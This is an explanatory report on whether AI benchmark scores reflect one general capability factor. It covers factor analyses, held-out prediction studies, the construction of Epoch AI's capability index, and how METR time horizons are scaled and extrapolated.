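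But when Kearns fitted the converted scores without including size, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same shares as with size included. The change of scale had therefore split the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor. Kearns has shown that size accounts for a good part of the correlation between tests and that the shape of the general factor depends on how researchers scale the scores, but neither finding means the factor is an illusion.

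Parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters because it trained on far more text, so a measure that included training data might account for more of the correlation.

It may not be right to control for size at all. If larger training runs raise many abilities together, then scale is the kind of common cause that Boyd and Khalidi thought a good category needs, and controlling for it removes the reason the abilities go together. The full correlation of 0.64 is the relevant figure for comparing a small model with a large one, while 0.48 is the figure for choosing between two models of the same size. If scale explained nearly all the differences in ability, though, forecasters could use it instead of test scores.

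### Three explanations of the same numbers

The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the positive manifold in 1904 and proposed that a single ability, which he called *g*, caused it. Krakauer separates the statistical claim that a first component accounts for much of the variance in test scores from the causal claim that people have one capacity that makes them better or worse at every test. People often conflate the two. Critics of Spearman have mostly accepted the statistical claim and disputed the causal one.

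Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 80 of them. Any two tests share about 64 abilities, so their correlation is about 64/80, or 0.8. The first component of three such tests explains 87% of the variance, as in the earlier examples.

A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. A child who reads well learns more from history books, and knowing history makes harder books easier to read. Something similar could happen in a language model if training on code made it better at following long arguments. The correlations would then come from real connections between abilities, but there would be no central capacity to measure.

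The two explanations differ in what they predict about new tests. If Spearman's account holds for language models, an index will predict scores on any test that depends heavily on the general ability, whatever its subject. On Thomson's account, the prediction depends on overlap. A narrow test that uses only 20 of the 100 abilities would correlate at about 0.4 with each of the broad tests, and a test of an ability outside the 100 wouldn't correlate with them at all. Dealing with missing information might be such an ability, if no current benchmark requires it. A first component of 87% on existing tests is equally likely on both accounts, so finding a larger one or estimating it more precisely wouldn't show which account is right.

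Some reasons to expect a positive manifold apply to models but not to people. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, that developers build each one to improve on earlier ones, and that companies train with known benchmarks in mind.

### A shared mechanism or a shared budget

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes completely different work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

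Hotels resemble the contingent world. Expensive ones tend to have both better beds and better food. Better beds don't improve the food, but owners with more money spend more on both.

AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained to predict large amounts of web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks, with little extra work on each task.

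Epoch AI analysed the scores behind the ECI and found that the first principal component explained about half of the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. This share is lower than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included understanding videos and building factories in a computer game. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models. This may have strengthened the general component, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the rest.

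The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at operating computers and doing office work but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Anthropic was known for focusing on software agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. It thinks the large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be better evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry if improvement spread freely from one to another. But they might buy such data even if its benefits spread widely.

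When the first component has positive weights on every test, the second must have some negative weights, because the method requires the two components to be uncorrelated. The second component therefore does not show that training for one task damages another. A model can be weak at mathematics relative to its general level and still be better at mathematics than its predecessor.

The same caution applies to one of Krakauer's results. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain in some areas at the expense of others. But removing a first component with nearly equal weights leaves each model with five residual scores that add up to about zero, and the average correlation between such scores will be about −0.25 whether or not there are trade-offs. The grouping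 Krakauer found is more informative because it also appears when he removes only the effect of dates. Competition mathematics then correlated at 0.86 with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic at 0.90 with coding, but school arithmetic and the science questions correlated at only 0.47.

Projections depend heavily on whether the world is deep or contingent. In a contingent world, a capability index predicts scores on new tests of abilities that developers have already invested in, as long as they keep investing. Most new benchmarks will test such abilities, since developers and benchmark makers focus on the same customers. But the index is a poor guide to other abilities, and it could rise for years while an ability that nobody funds does not improve.

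A trend that depends on investment continues only while the investment does. In the contingent world, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." It still expects broad progress, because developers have the money and methods to work on everything at once, as long as they can get suitable data and computing power. A forecaster who believes this should consider companies' budgets and priorities as much as the past slope of the index. If a company decided that creative writing didn't sell, its writing scores could level off while its coding scores kept rising, and the past correlation between them wouldn't have helped predict the split. A shared mechanism would make such a split much less likely, because progress on coding would also improve writing.

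The difference is greatest for real work. Suppose an insurer's rules for handling claims exist only in the memory of two senior clerks, so no developer has trained a model on them. If one general ability determines performance on every task, models should gradually get better at handling these claims as they improve overall, without anyone working on claims specifically. If each ability takes separate work, somebody first has to write down the rules or record enough decisions for a model to learn from, and the insurer may be too small a customer to justify a developer's effort.

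Correlations can't show which of the two possibilities is true, because benchmark scores would look almost the same under either. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on different kinds of task and measuring what else improves. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for it. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, and a set chosen from these would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

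### Whether the general factor lasts

Krakauer looked for signs that a mechanism or a spending pattern had changed. He divided models into four periods by release date and analysed each period separately, using MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. Because the models in the later periods came out within months of one another, release dates have little effect on the results for those periods.

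| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 companies all used the same method, training larger models on more text, so their models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. Then the companies began to specialise. The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improved most on problems where a long search for the answer helps. If this is right, the general factor was strong because of how companies happened to build models at the time, and a new method weakened it within about a year.

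The sample is too small to establish this. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance. A share of 64% is therefore hardly distinguishable from chance, though it is also compatible with a strong general factor. Krakauer also reports a second component with an eigenvalue of 1.88, but the four eigenvalues must add up to 4 and the first is already 2.56. The correct figure is about 1.4, which still passes Kaiser's rule, though Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the second factor suggestive.

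The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, came before reasoning models and rests on slightly more data, but it is still weak evidence. With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.73 between two tests is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.96.

Saturation could also produce a decline. In the example with three tests, suppose the shared part of the scores has four times the variance of the unique part, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If all the models improve until their scores bunch together near the top of the scale, the variance of the shared part might shrink to equal that of the unique part. The correlation would then fall to 0.5 and the first component's share of the variance from 87% to 67%, even though the models' abilities are as closely connected as before. MMLU, school arithmetic and coding were all approaching saturation by late 2024, so saturation probably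 caused some of the decline Krakauer found.

When Krakauer pooled the periods and added models one at a time, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance. Its share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. The weights on the four tests hardly changed. With a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions included, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated the component by 6.4 degrees. A rotation of that size leaves the weights almost identical, though Krakauer calls it "The Great Rotation". Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models in 2026, after reasoning models had become common, and also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

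Pooled samples include both weak and strong models, which the general factor separates very well. Leading models released at about the same time differ much less in general capability, so each company's specialities matter more. This is how Claude Opus 5.5 could lead the Artificial Analysis index without coming first on most of its benchmarks. The general factor is therefore more reliable for predicting how a much stronger model will do on a new test than for choosing between two models at the top of the same ranking.

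## Prediction tests: forecasting a benchmark left out of the index

A general factor summarises existing scores, but a forecaster wants to predict scores that nobody has collected. In held-out prediction, researchers test whether an index can be used this way by hiding some of the existing scores and predicting them from the rest.

### Why predicting is harder than fitting

A statistical model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data. If a researcher uses ordinary regression to predict the law scores of 20 AI models from ten columns of random numbers, it will typically appear to explain about 53% of the variance (10/19), because it fits ten weights to chance patterns in the data. On 20 new AI models, the same weights would usually do worse than guessing the average law score for every model.

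An index also correlates with any test it contains partly because that test is included in it. The average of three unrelated tests, for example, explains a third of the variance in each. A fair check requires removing the target test from the index, then predicting the scores of models whose results on that test were not used in the fitting.

The forecaster needs some results on the target test. An index measures how strong a model is but not how hard a new test is, which has to be estimated from other models' scores. In the studies below, projecting across tests therefore means predicting one model's score on a test that other models have already taken.

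### Observational scaling laws

The approach goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues used 77 public base models from 21 families, whereas ordinary scaling laws require a series of models trained for the purpose. Three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and the first explained nearly 80%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

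Their law has two parts:

S = θ log C + ν

log(Y / (1 − Y)) = α + β·S

S is a model's position on the three components, and C is its training compute. θ and ν describe how efficiently a family of models turns compute into ability, so they differ between families. Y is the success rate on a more complex task, and α and β are the same for every family. Measuring S from ordinary benchmarks makes the first equation unnecessary, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret.

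Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 trained with more. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. The team also used the results of much weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. They held out only the top tenth of models for this test, though, so luck may have played some part.

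They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and compared them with 20 newer models that September. The curves for the emergent tasks still fit, even for Llama 3.1 405B. This is stronger evidence than the other checks because the team couldn't adjust the curves to suit models that didn't exist yet. But the check covered only four months, and it ended just before the first reasoning models appeared.

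### Filling in a table of scores

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) groups this law with methods that fill in missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks. These methods use only total scores and ignore any information in a model's individual answers.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. Their method, BenchPress, estimates each model's overall level and each benchmark's difficulty, then adds a correction based on two factors. They chose two because using more made predictions of hidden scores worse. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points.

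A simpler method, which predicted each score from the few benchmarks most correlated with the target, also had a median error of about 4.6 points, but it could fill only 84% of the cells. The general method's advantage in this comparison was therefore more in coverage than in accuracy. Subject labels mattered little. Removing all the other benchmarks in the target's subject made no clear difference to the errors, but removing those that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more did.

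The errors are small enough to estimate roughly where a model stands, but too large to rank models with similar scores. The completed table ordered pairs of models correctly 92% of the time when their scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 84% of the time when near-ties were included.

Some benchmarks are much harder to predict. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applied a similar test to 54 measures of agent performance. Typical errors reached 22 points on ResearchCodeBench, 20 on FinanceAgent and 17 on the biology test LAB-Bench. According to the paper, these benchmarks measure abilities that the others hardly cover. Random error in their scores could also make them unpredictable, so a large prediction error doesn't by itself show that a benchmark measures a separate ability.

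### Zhu's test on economic benchmarks

Economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, are a demanding test of a general index because many buyers care more about them than about exams. Zhu (2026) asked in *One Capability or Many?* whether these benchmarks measure anything that a general index misses.

The data come from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. After dropping models with too few scores, Zhu had 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work in a computer terminal), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (customer service with software tools). The main results use the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

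Zhu fixed four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, before collecting the data. According to the computer's file records, the plan preceded the data by 59 minutes, but such records are weaker proof than registering the plan publicly in advance.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5%: supported |
| It tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5%: supported |
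| Removing the effect of date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points: not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor passes parallel analysis | None did: not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Supported with linear methods |

Adjusting for date reduced the dominant factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a fall of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the fall runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so it includes zero. Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point therefore means little, especially since Zhu based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns. With one entry per model instead of one per configuration, the fall was 24.1 points.

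The four economic benchmarks grouped together only when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors. They then lined up most closely with the same factor, but so did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. "Economic" therefore seems a poor name for what the six benchmarks share.

Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Zhu made each prediction for configurations not used in fitting, and recalculated the factors each time so that the hidden scores could not influence them. The table shows averages over the four target benchmarks, with errors in standard deviations of the target's scores.

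| Information used | Variance explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| First of the three factors | 11% | 0.95 |
| All three factors | 81% | 0.43 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% | 0.44 |

A plain average provides most of the predictive accuracy. Using all three factors instead reduced the squared error on the economic benchmarks by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055). The reduction was clear for three of these benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench. It was slightly larger on average for the eight other benchmarks (0.048), so the information that an average loses isn't specifically economic.

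### Why the first factor alone does badly

The 11% probably comes from how the analysis divides the scores, rather than from a lack of general capability. Zhu's rotated factors overlap heavily. Even after the adjustment for date, two of the three pairs correlated at about 0.7. The formula used to compute the factor scores for prediction then removes much of this overlap, leaving mainly what is specific to each factor.

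Suppose a test score is the sum of two abilities that correlate at 0.7. The first ability alone explains 85% of the variance in the score, but the part of it unrelated to the second ability explains only 15%. Zhu's first factor resembles this leftover part, while the average of the benchmarks is much closer to what people mean by general capability. The low figure is therefore a reason to be careful with the label "first factor", which can refer to the broadest dimension in one analysis and to a narrow remainder in another.

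### How the two kinds of test can disagree

The structural test indicates one factor, yet three factors predict better than one index. Both results can be right because the two tests have different thresholds. With 96 configurations, the second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to stand out from random data, but it had 0.91. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the total of 12, which left little for the others. The prediction test only requires an improvement larger than its own uncertainty, and a pattern too weak to count as a factor can still reduce the errors by a few hundredths.

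The gain does depend on the statistical method. It appears with two linear methods, which add up weighted factor scores. With random forests and gradient boosting, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. Those losses are five to six times as large as the gain. The rotation may also explain these losses. A linear method can recover general capability by adding the three scores, but a tree has to approximate the sum with many cut-offs, and 96 cases are too few to do that well.

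Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, so whether the last hypothesis passed depended on which method was chosen later. The linear method is a reasonable choice, since it also gave the best predictions when using the plain average. The safest reading is that several factors, when combined well, predict slightly better than the average, and that the average is hard to beat by much.

### How demanding the test was

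When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, as did the closely related Terminal-Bench Hard when Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1. The 77% therefore describes how well an index that already contains several economic benchmarks predicts another one. Zhu acknowledges not having run the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks together, which would show whether exams and coding tests predict economic scores on their own.

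Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variance, so part of the index's success consists of telling old models from new ones.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict results for single occupations. One language model wrote 50 work requests for each of 43 occupations, and another judged ten models' replies. The paper compares the resulting rankings with GDPval's for the same occupation and reports an average rank correlation of 0.67. In most comparisons, these tests predicted GDPval's rankings at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, so a test of the same occupation seems to be a somewhat better guide than a general benchmark.

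The whole set of occupational tests also costs under $1,000, while Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000. But with only ten models, an observed correlation of 0.67 for any one occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. GDPval also has only 30 tasks per occupation, so random error affects its ranking of models within an occupation much more than its overall ranking. Wan and colleagues compare one benchmark with another, whereas Zhu's baseline averages a whole set, so the two results don't show whether an occupational test would beat a good index.

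### What an index can miss

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with their rankings on LMArena, the site that runs the Chatbot Arena votes. Models that scored higher on the puzzles didn't necessarily rank higher with users. The researchers conclude that tests of "intelligence" poorly predict what people want from a model.

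This is good evidence against using ARC-AGI alone as a general measure, but weaker evidence against averages, because a plain average of task scores agreed well with Chatbot Arena votes in the study by Maimon and colleagues. ARC-AGI may be an unusual test. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the benchmarks that best predict all the others, one search selected two versions of ARC-AGI. They think the puzzles capture a kind of reasoning for which no other benchmark is a good substitute.

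Dhar and colleagues would define generality as a model's expected performance over a stated range of tasks, without assuming a hidden trait behind it. This definition avoids the dispute about Spearman's *g* and makes the limits of an average easier to see. An average over one range of tasks supports predictions about other tasks from that range, but showing that a new task belongs to the range requires a separate argument.

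Models with high scores differ even more in how readily they admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience to calculate a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The models ran at different effort settings, which may explain some of the spread, but hardly all of it. Four models are too few to establish that the rate is unrelated to general capability, but they show that models near the top of an index can have very different rates.

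Yet AA-Omniscience is one of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's study, and its overall score correlates positively with all the others. The overall score combines knowledge with a penalty for wrong answers, so it can hide differences in how often models answer wrongly. On a 100-question test scored as right answers minus wrong ones, a model that gets 60 right and answers 59% of the rest wrongly scores about 36. One that gets 40 right and answers 4% of the rest wrongly scores about 38. (The numbers of right answers are invented.) Despite the similar scores, the first model gives about 24 false answers and the second gives two or three. For a law firm or a hospital, that difference could matter more than the score.

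### From other tests to later models

There is good evidence, within limits, that a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its score on another. If a model has been tested on several benchmarks, and other models have been tested on the one in question, an average or a few factors will usually predict the missing score to within several points. Predictions are weakest for benchmarks unlike any in the index, for comparisons between models with similar scores, and for properties such as the hallucination rate that a total score can hide.

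These tests don't show whether a trend will continue, because they predict a new model's missing scores from its other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 27 models using tables that contained only earlier releases. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. These medians understate the error on hidden scores, because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, about five in six of the errors on its hidden scores are larger than the reported median. Someone forecasting the best model of December 2027 has none of that model's scores. To use the approach of Ruan and colleagues, the forecaster would need to know the model's compute and its family's efficiency, but nobody has trained the model and the family may not exist.

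The relations between tests can also change over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of their newest third of models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a sharper break with a different method. A language model compared full records of how AI models had solved easy problems, and the researchers used its judgments to estimate how the next half-year's models would do on hard ones. In mathematics and science, the estimates did no better in four of ten periods than a simple guess based on the average ability of the previous period's models. Judgments calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

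*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* checks for this kind of drift. It fits a curve to the best scores that models reach at each level of training compute in one period, then tests the curve on models from the next period. But it compares the two periods only at levels of compute they share, so a curve that passes can still fail for the larger models that most forecasts are about.

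## Measurement: what one unit of capability means

Predicting a missing test score requires only that test's scale, but forecasting over time requires more, because the slope of a trend line depends on how far apart the index places models. If the best model gained ten index points last year and five this year, this shows that progress slowed only if a point stands for the same amount of improvement in both years. This requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale for temperature, but finishing places in a race don't form one for speed, because the winner may be a second ahead of the runner-up, who may be a minute ahead of third place.

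### How the ECI is built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They relate a model's score on a benchmark to two numbers on the same scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply its scores rise as C passes D. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

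On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above that scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. With a slope of 2, the same three models score 50%, 88% and 98%. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but it saturates quickly.

The formula can be used to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is also 1. Model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 2. Model C takes only the easy one and scores 50%, so its capability is 0. B and C are two units apart, and the formula predicts that C would score 27% on the hard benchmark.

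Real scores never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

Benchmark scores can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI rescales these numbers, giving GPT-5 150 and Claude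 3.5 Sonnet 130. These values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 23°C isn't 15% hotter than 20°C. A scale with an arbitrary zero and unit can still have equal intervals, as Celsius does.

The formula fits well for one so simple. In held-out prediction, it explained 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. It works less well for benchmarks with few scores, and for new benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero. The curve is almost flat near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these new benchmarks. Some errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

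The estimated rate of progress depends only modestly on which of Epoch AI's benchmarks are used. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The leading models' yearly gain had a median of 0.54 units, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Random subsets can't correct for a type of task missing from the whole collection, though. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, because the method uses each benchmark's total score. Splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence without adding information.

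### How METR turns human time into a time horizon

METR measures how hard its tasks are by how long they take people, so it doesn't have to infer difficulty from the models' scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how this worked for the 228 software tasks that METR used until May 2026. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two successes took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times, and a program scored the results.

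METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A research note that METR (2026) published in March gives a formula equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is 30 minutes. With a β of 0.5 the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes.

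Because two numbers describe the whole curve, results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on tasks it usually fails. The 50% horizon can also fall when a model does better, which a sound measure of ability shouldn't do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

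The logistic curve is used for convenience, and other curves give similar results near the 50% point. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both METR's curve and one on which success decays exponentially with human time, on an online collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, which would change with different tasks or people.

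### Two scales with one relationship

Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability scores predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

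GPT-4's capability of 1.60 predicts a time horizon of just under four minutes, close to the four minutes that Nguyen and Fithian report. Individual benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 for the 18 that had enough data. The agreement isn't circular, because the 38 benchmarks in this test didn't include METR's results, which the current ECI does include. Release dates probably account for some of the agreement, though.

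According to the formula, a gain of 0.19 units of capability anywhere on the scale doubles the horizon. On the published ECI, a doubling corresponded to roughly 5 points at launch. The same run of models therefore forms a straight line on a chart of the ECI and an exponential curve on a chart of horizons in minutes. Progress may look steady on the first chart and explosive on the second, although both describe nearly the same thing.

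### What the scores fix and what the curve adds

Lewis argues that neither chart shows the true shape of progress. Benchmark scores are decent evidence that one model is better than another, but the distances between models on a capability index come from the curve that its makers assumed. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as equal steps. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the second step would be about a third smaller than the first. Near the top of the scale, the two assumptions differ much more:

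| Rise in score | Gain in capability, logistic curve | Gain in capability, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and the data couldn't separate them. Each explained between 86% and 87% of the variance in held-out scores.

The effect on the ECI as a whole is smaller than the table suggests, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle range of another, where the two shapes nearly match. Lewis accepts that a different curve would change the gaps between particular models but leave the broad picture much the same. Replacing every model's ECI with its rank also changes little, since ECI and rank correlate at about 0.97.

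Lewis's more serious objection is to the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Suppose AI models improve less each year, while new benchmarks draw their questions from an ever narrower band of difficulty. Scores on the new benchmarks would climb as fast as before, because a small gain in ability would let a model answer many more questions. The ECI's method can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well the assumed shape fits the real curves.

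This possibility is realistic because benchmark authors design their benchmarks around current models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and suggests that this change may have produced some of that year's apparent acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the method has handled them correctly.

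Statisticians can avoid the assumption with Mokken scaling, which lets each benchmark have a curve of any rising shape, but the data then determine only the order of the models. A Rasch model is stricter and requires every test item to have the same slope. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor, about 2.7, so the unit is equal across items. The ECI's unit isn't equal across benchmarks, because it multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by about 7.4 on one with a slope of 2.

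But even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering a certain kind of question correctly. Lewis calls such a scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing". A pupil who gets six sums out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first pupil is 50% better. Converting the scores into odds doesn't help, since the same reasoning would make the first pupil 2.25 times as good.

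### A step of 426 minutes or of 1.3 doublings

Minutes are poor units of ability, although they look firmer than index points because an hour is the same length whatever the task. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute increase is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. As Lewis points out, anyone who takes capability to be proportional to minutes must accept that this single update advanced AI further than everything that came before it.

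The same step is unremarkable when counted in doublings. The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is a factor of about 2.5, or 1.3 doublings, while the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to Opus 4.5's 293 was about 6.2 doublings.

The measurements are also too imprecise to rely on heavily. Cotra reports that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take humans. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* gives the interval for Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two models attempted the same tasks, so some of the error cancels when they are compared, but the size of the improvement from one to the other remains very uncertain.

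Lewis gives a reason to prefer doublings, based on research on people. The time a person needs for a task tends to grow exponentially with its difficulty, and a more able person takes a roughly constant fraction of the time a less able person needs. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired when both did tasks from METR's codebase. Few would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable, especially as they already knew the code. If ability works this way, equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by the same factor, so the logarithm of the horizon is closer to an interval scale than the horizon itself.

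Each additional 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon. A chart of these raw scores therefore looks almost the same as the familiar chart of time horizons on a logarithmic axis.

Minutes may still be the better unit for some purposes. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much to them. Lewis considers this reasonable in principle but doubts that horizons track economic value closely. The right unit therefore depends on what the forecast is about.

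### Extending the line

Suppose the best model's horizon was four hours last year and is eight hours now. In three years it will reach 20 hours if it keeps growing by four hours a year, or 64 hours if it keeps doubling every year. Both forecasts fit the data perfectly, as "green" and "grue" did.

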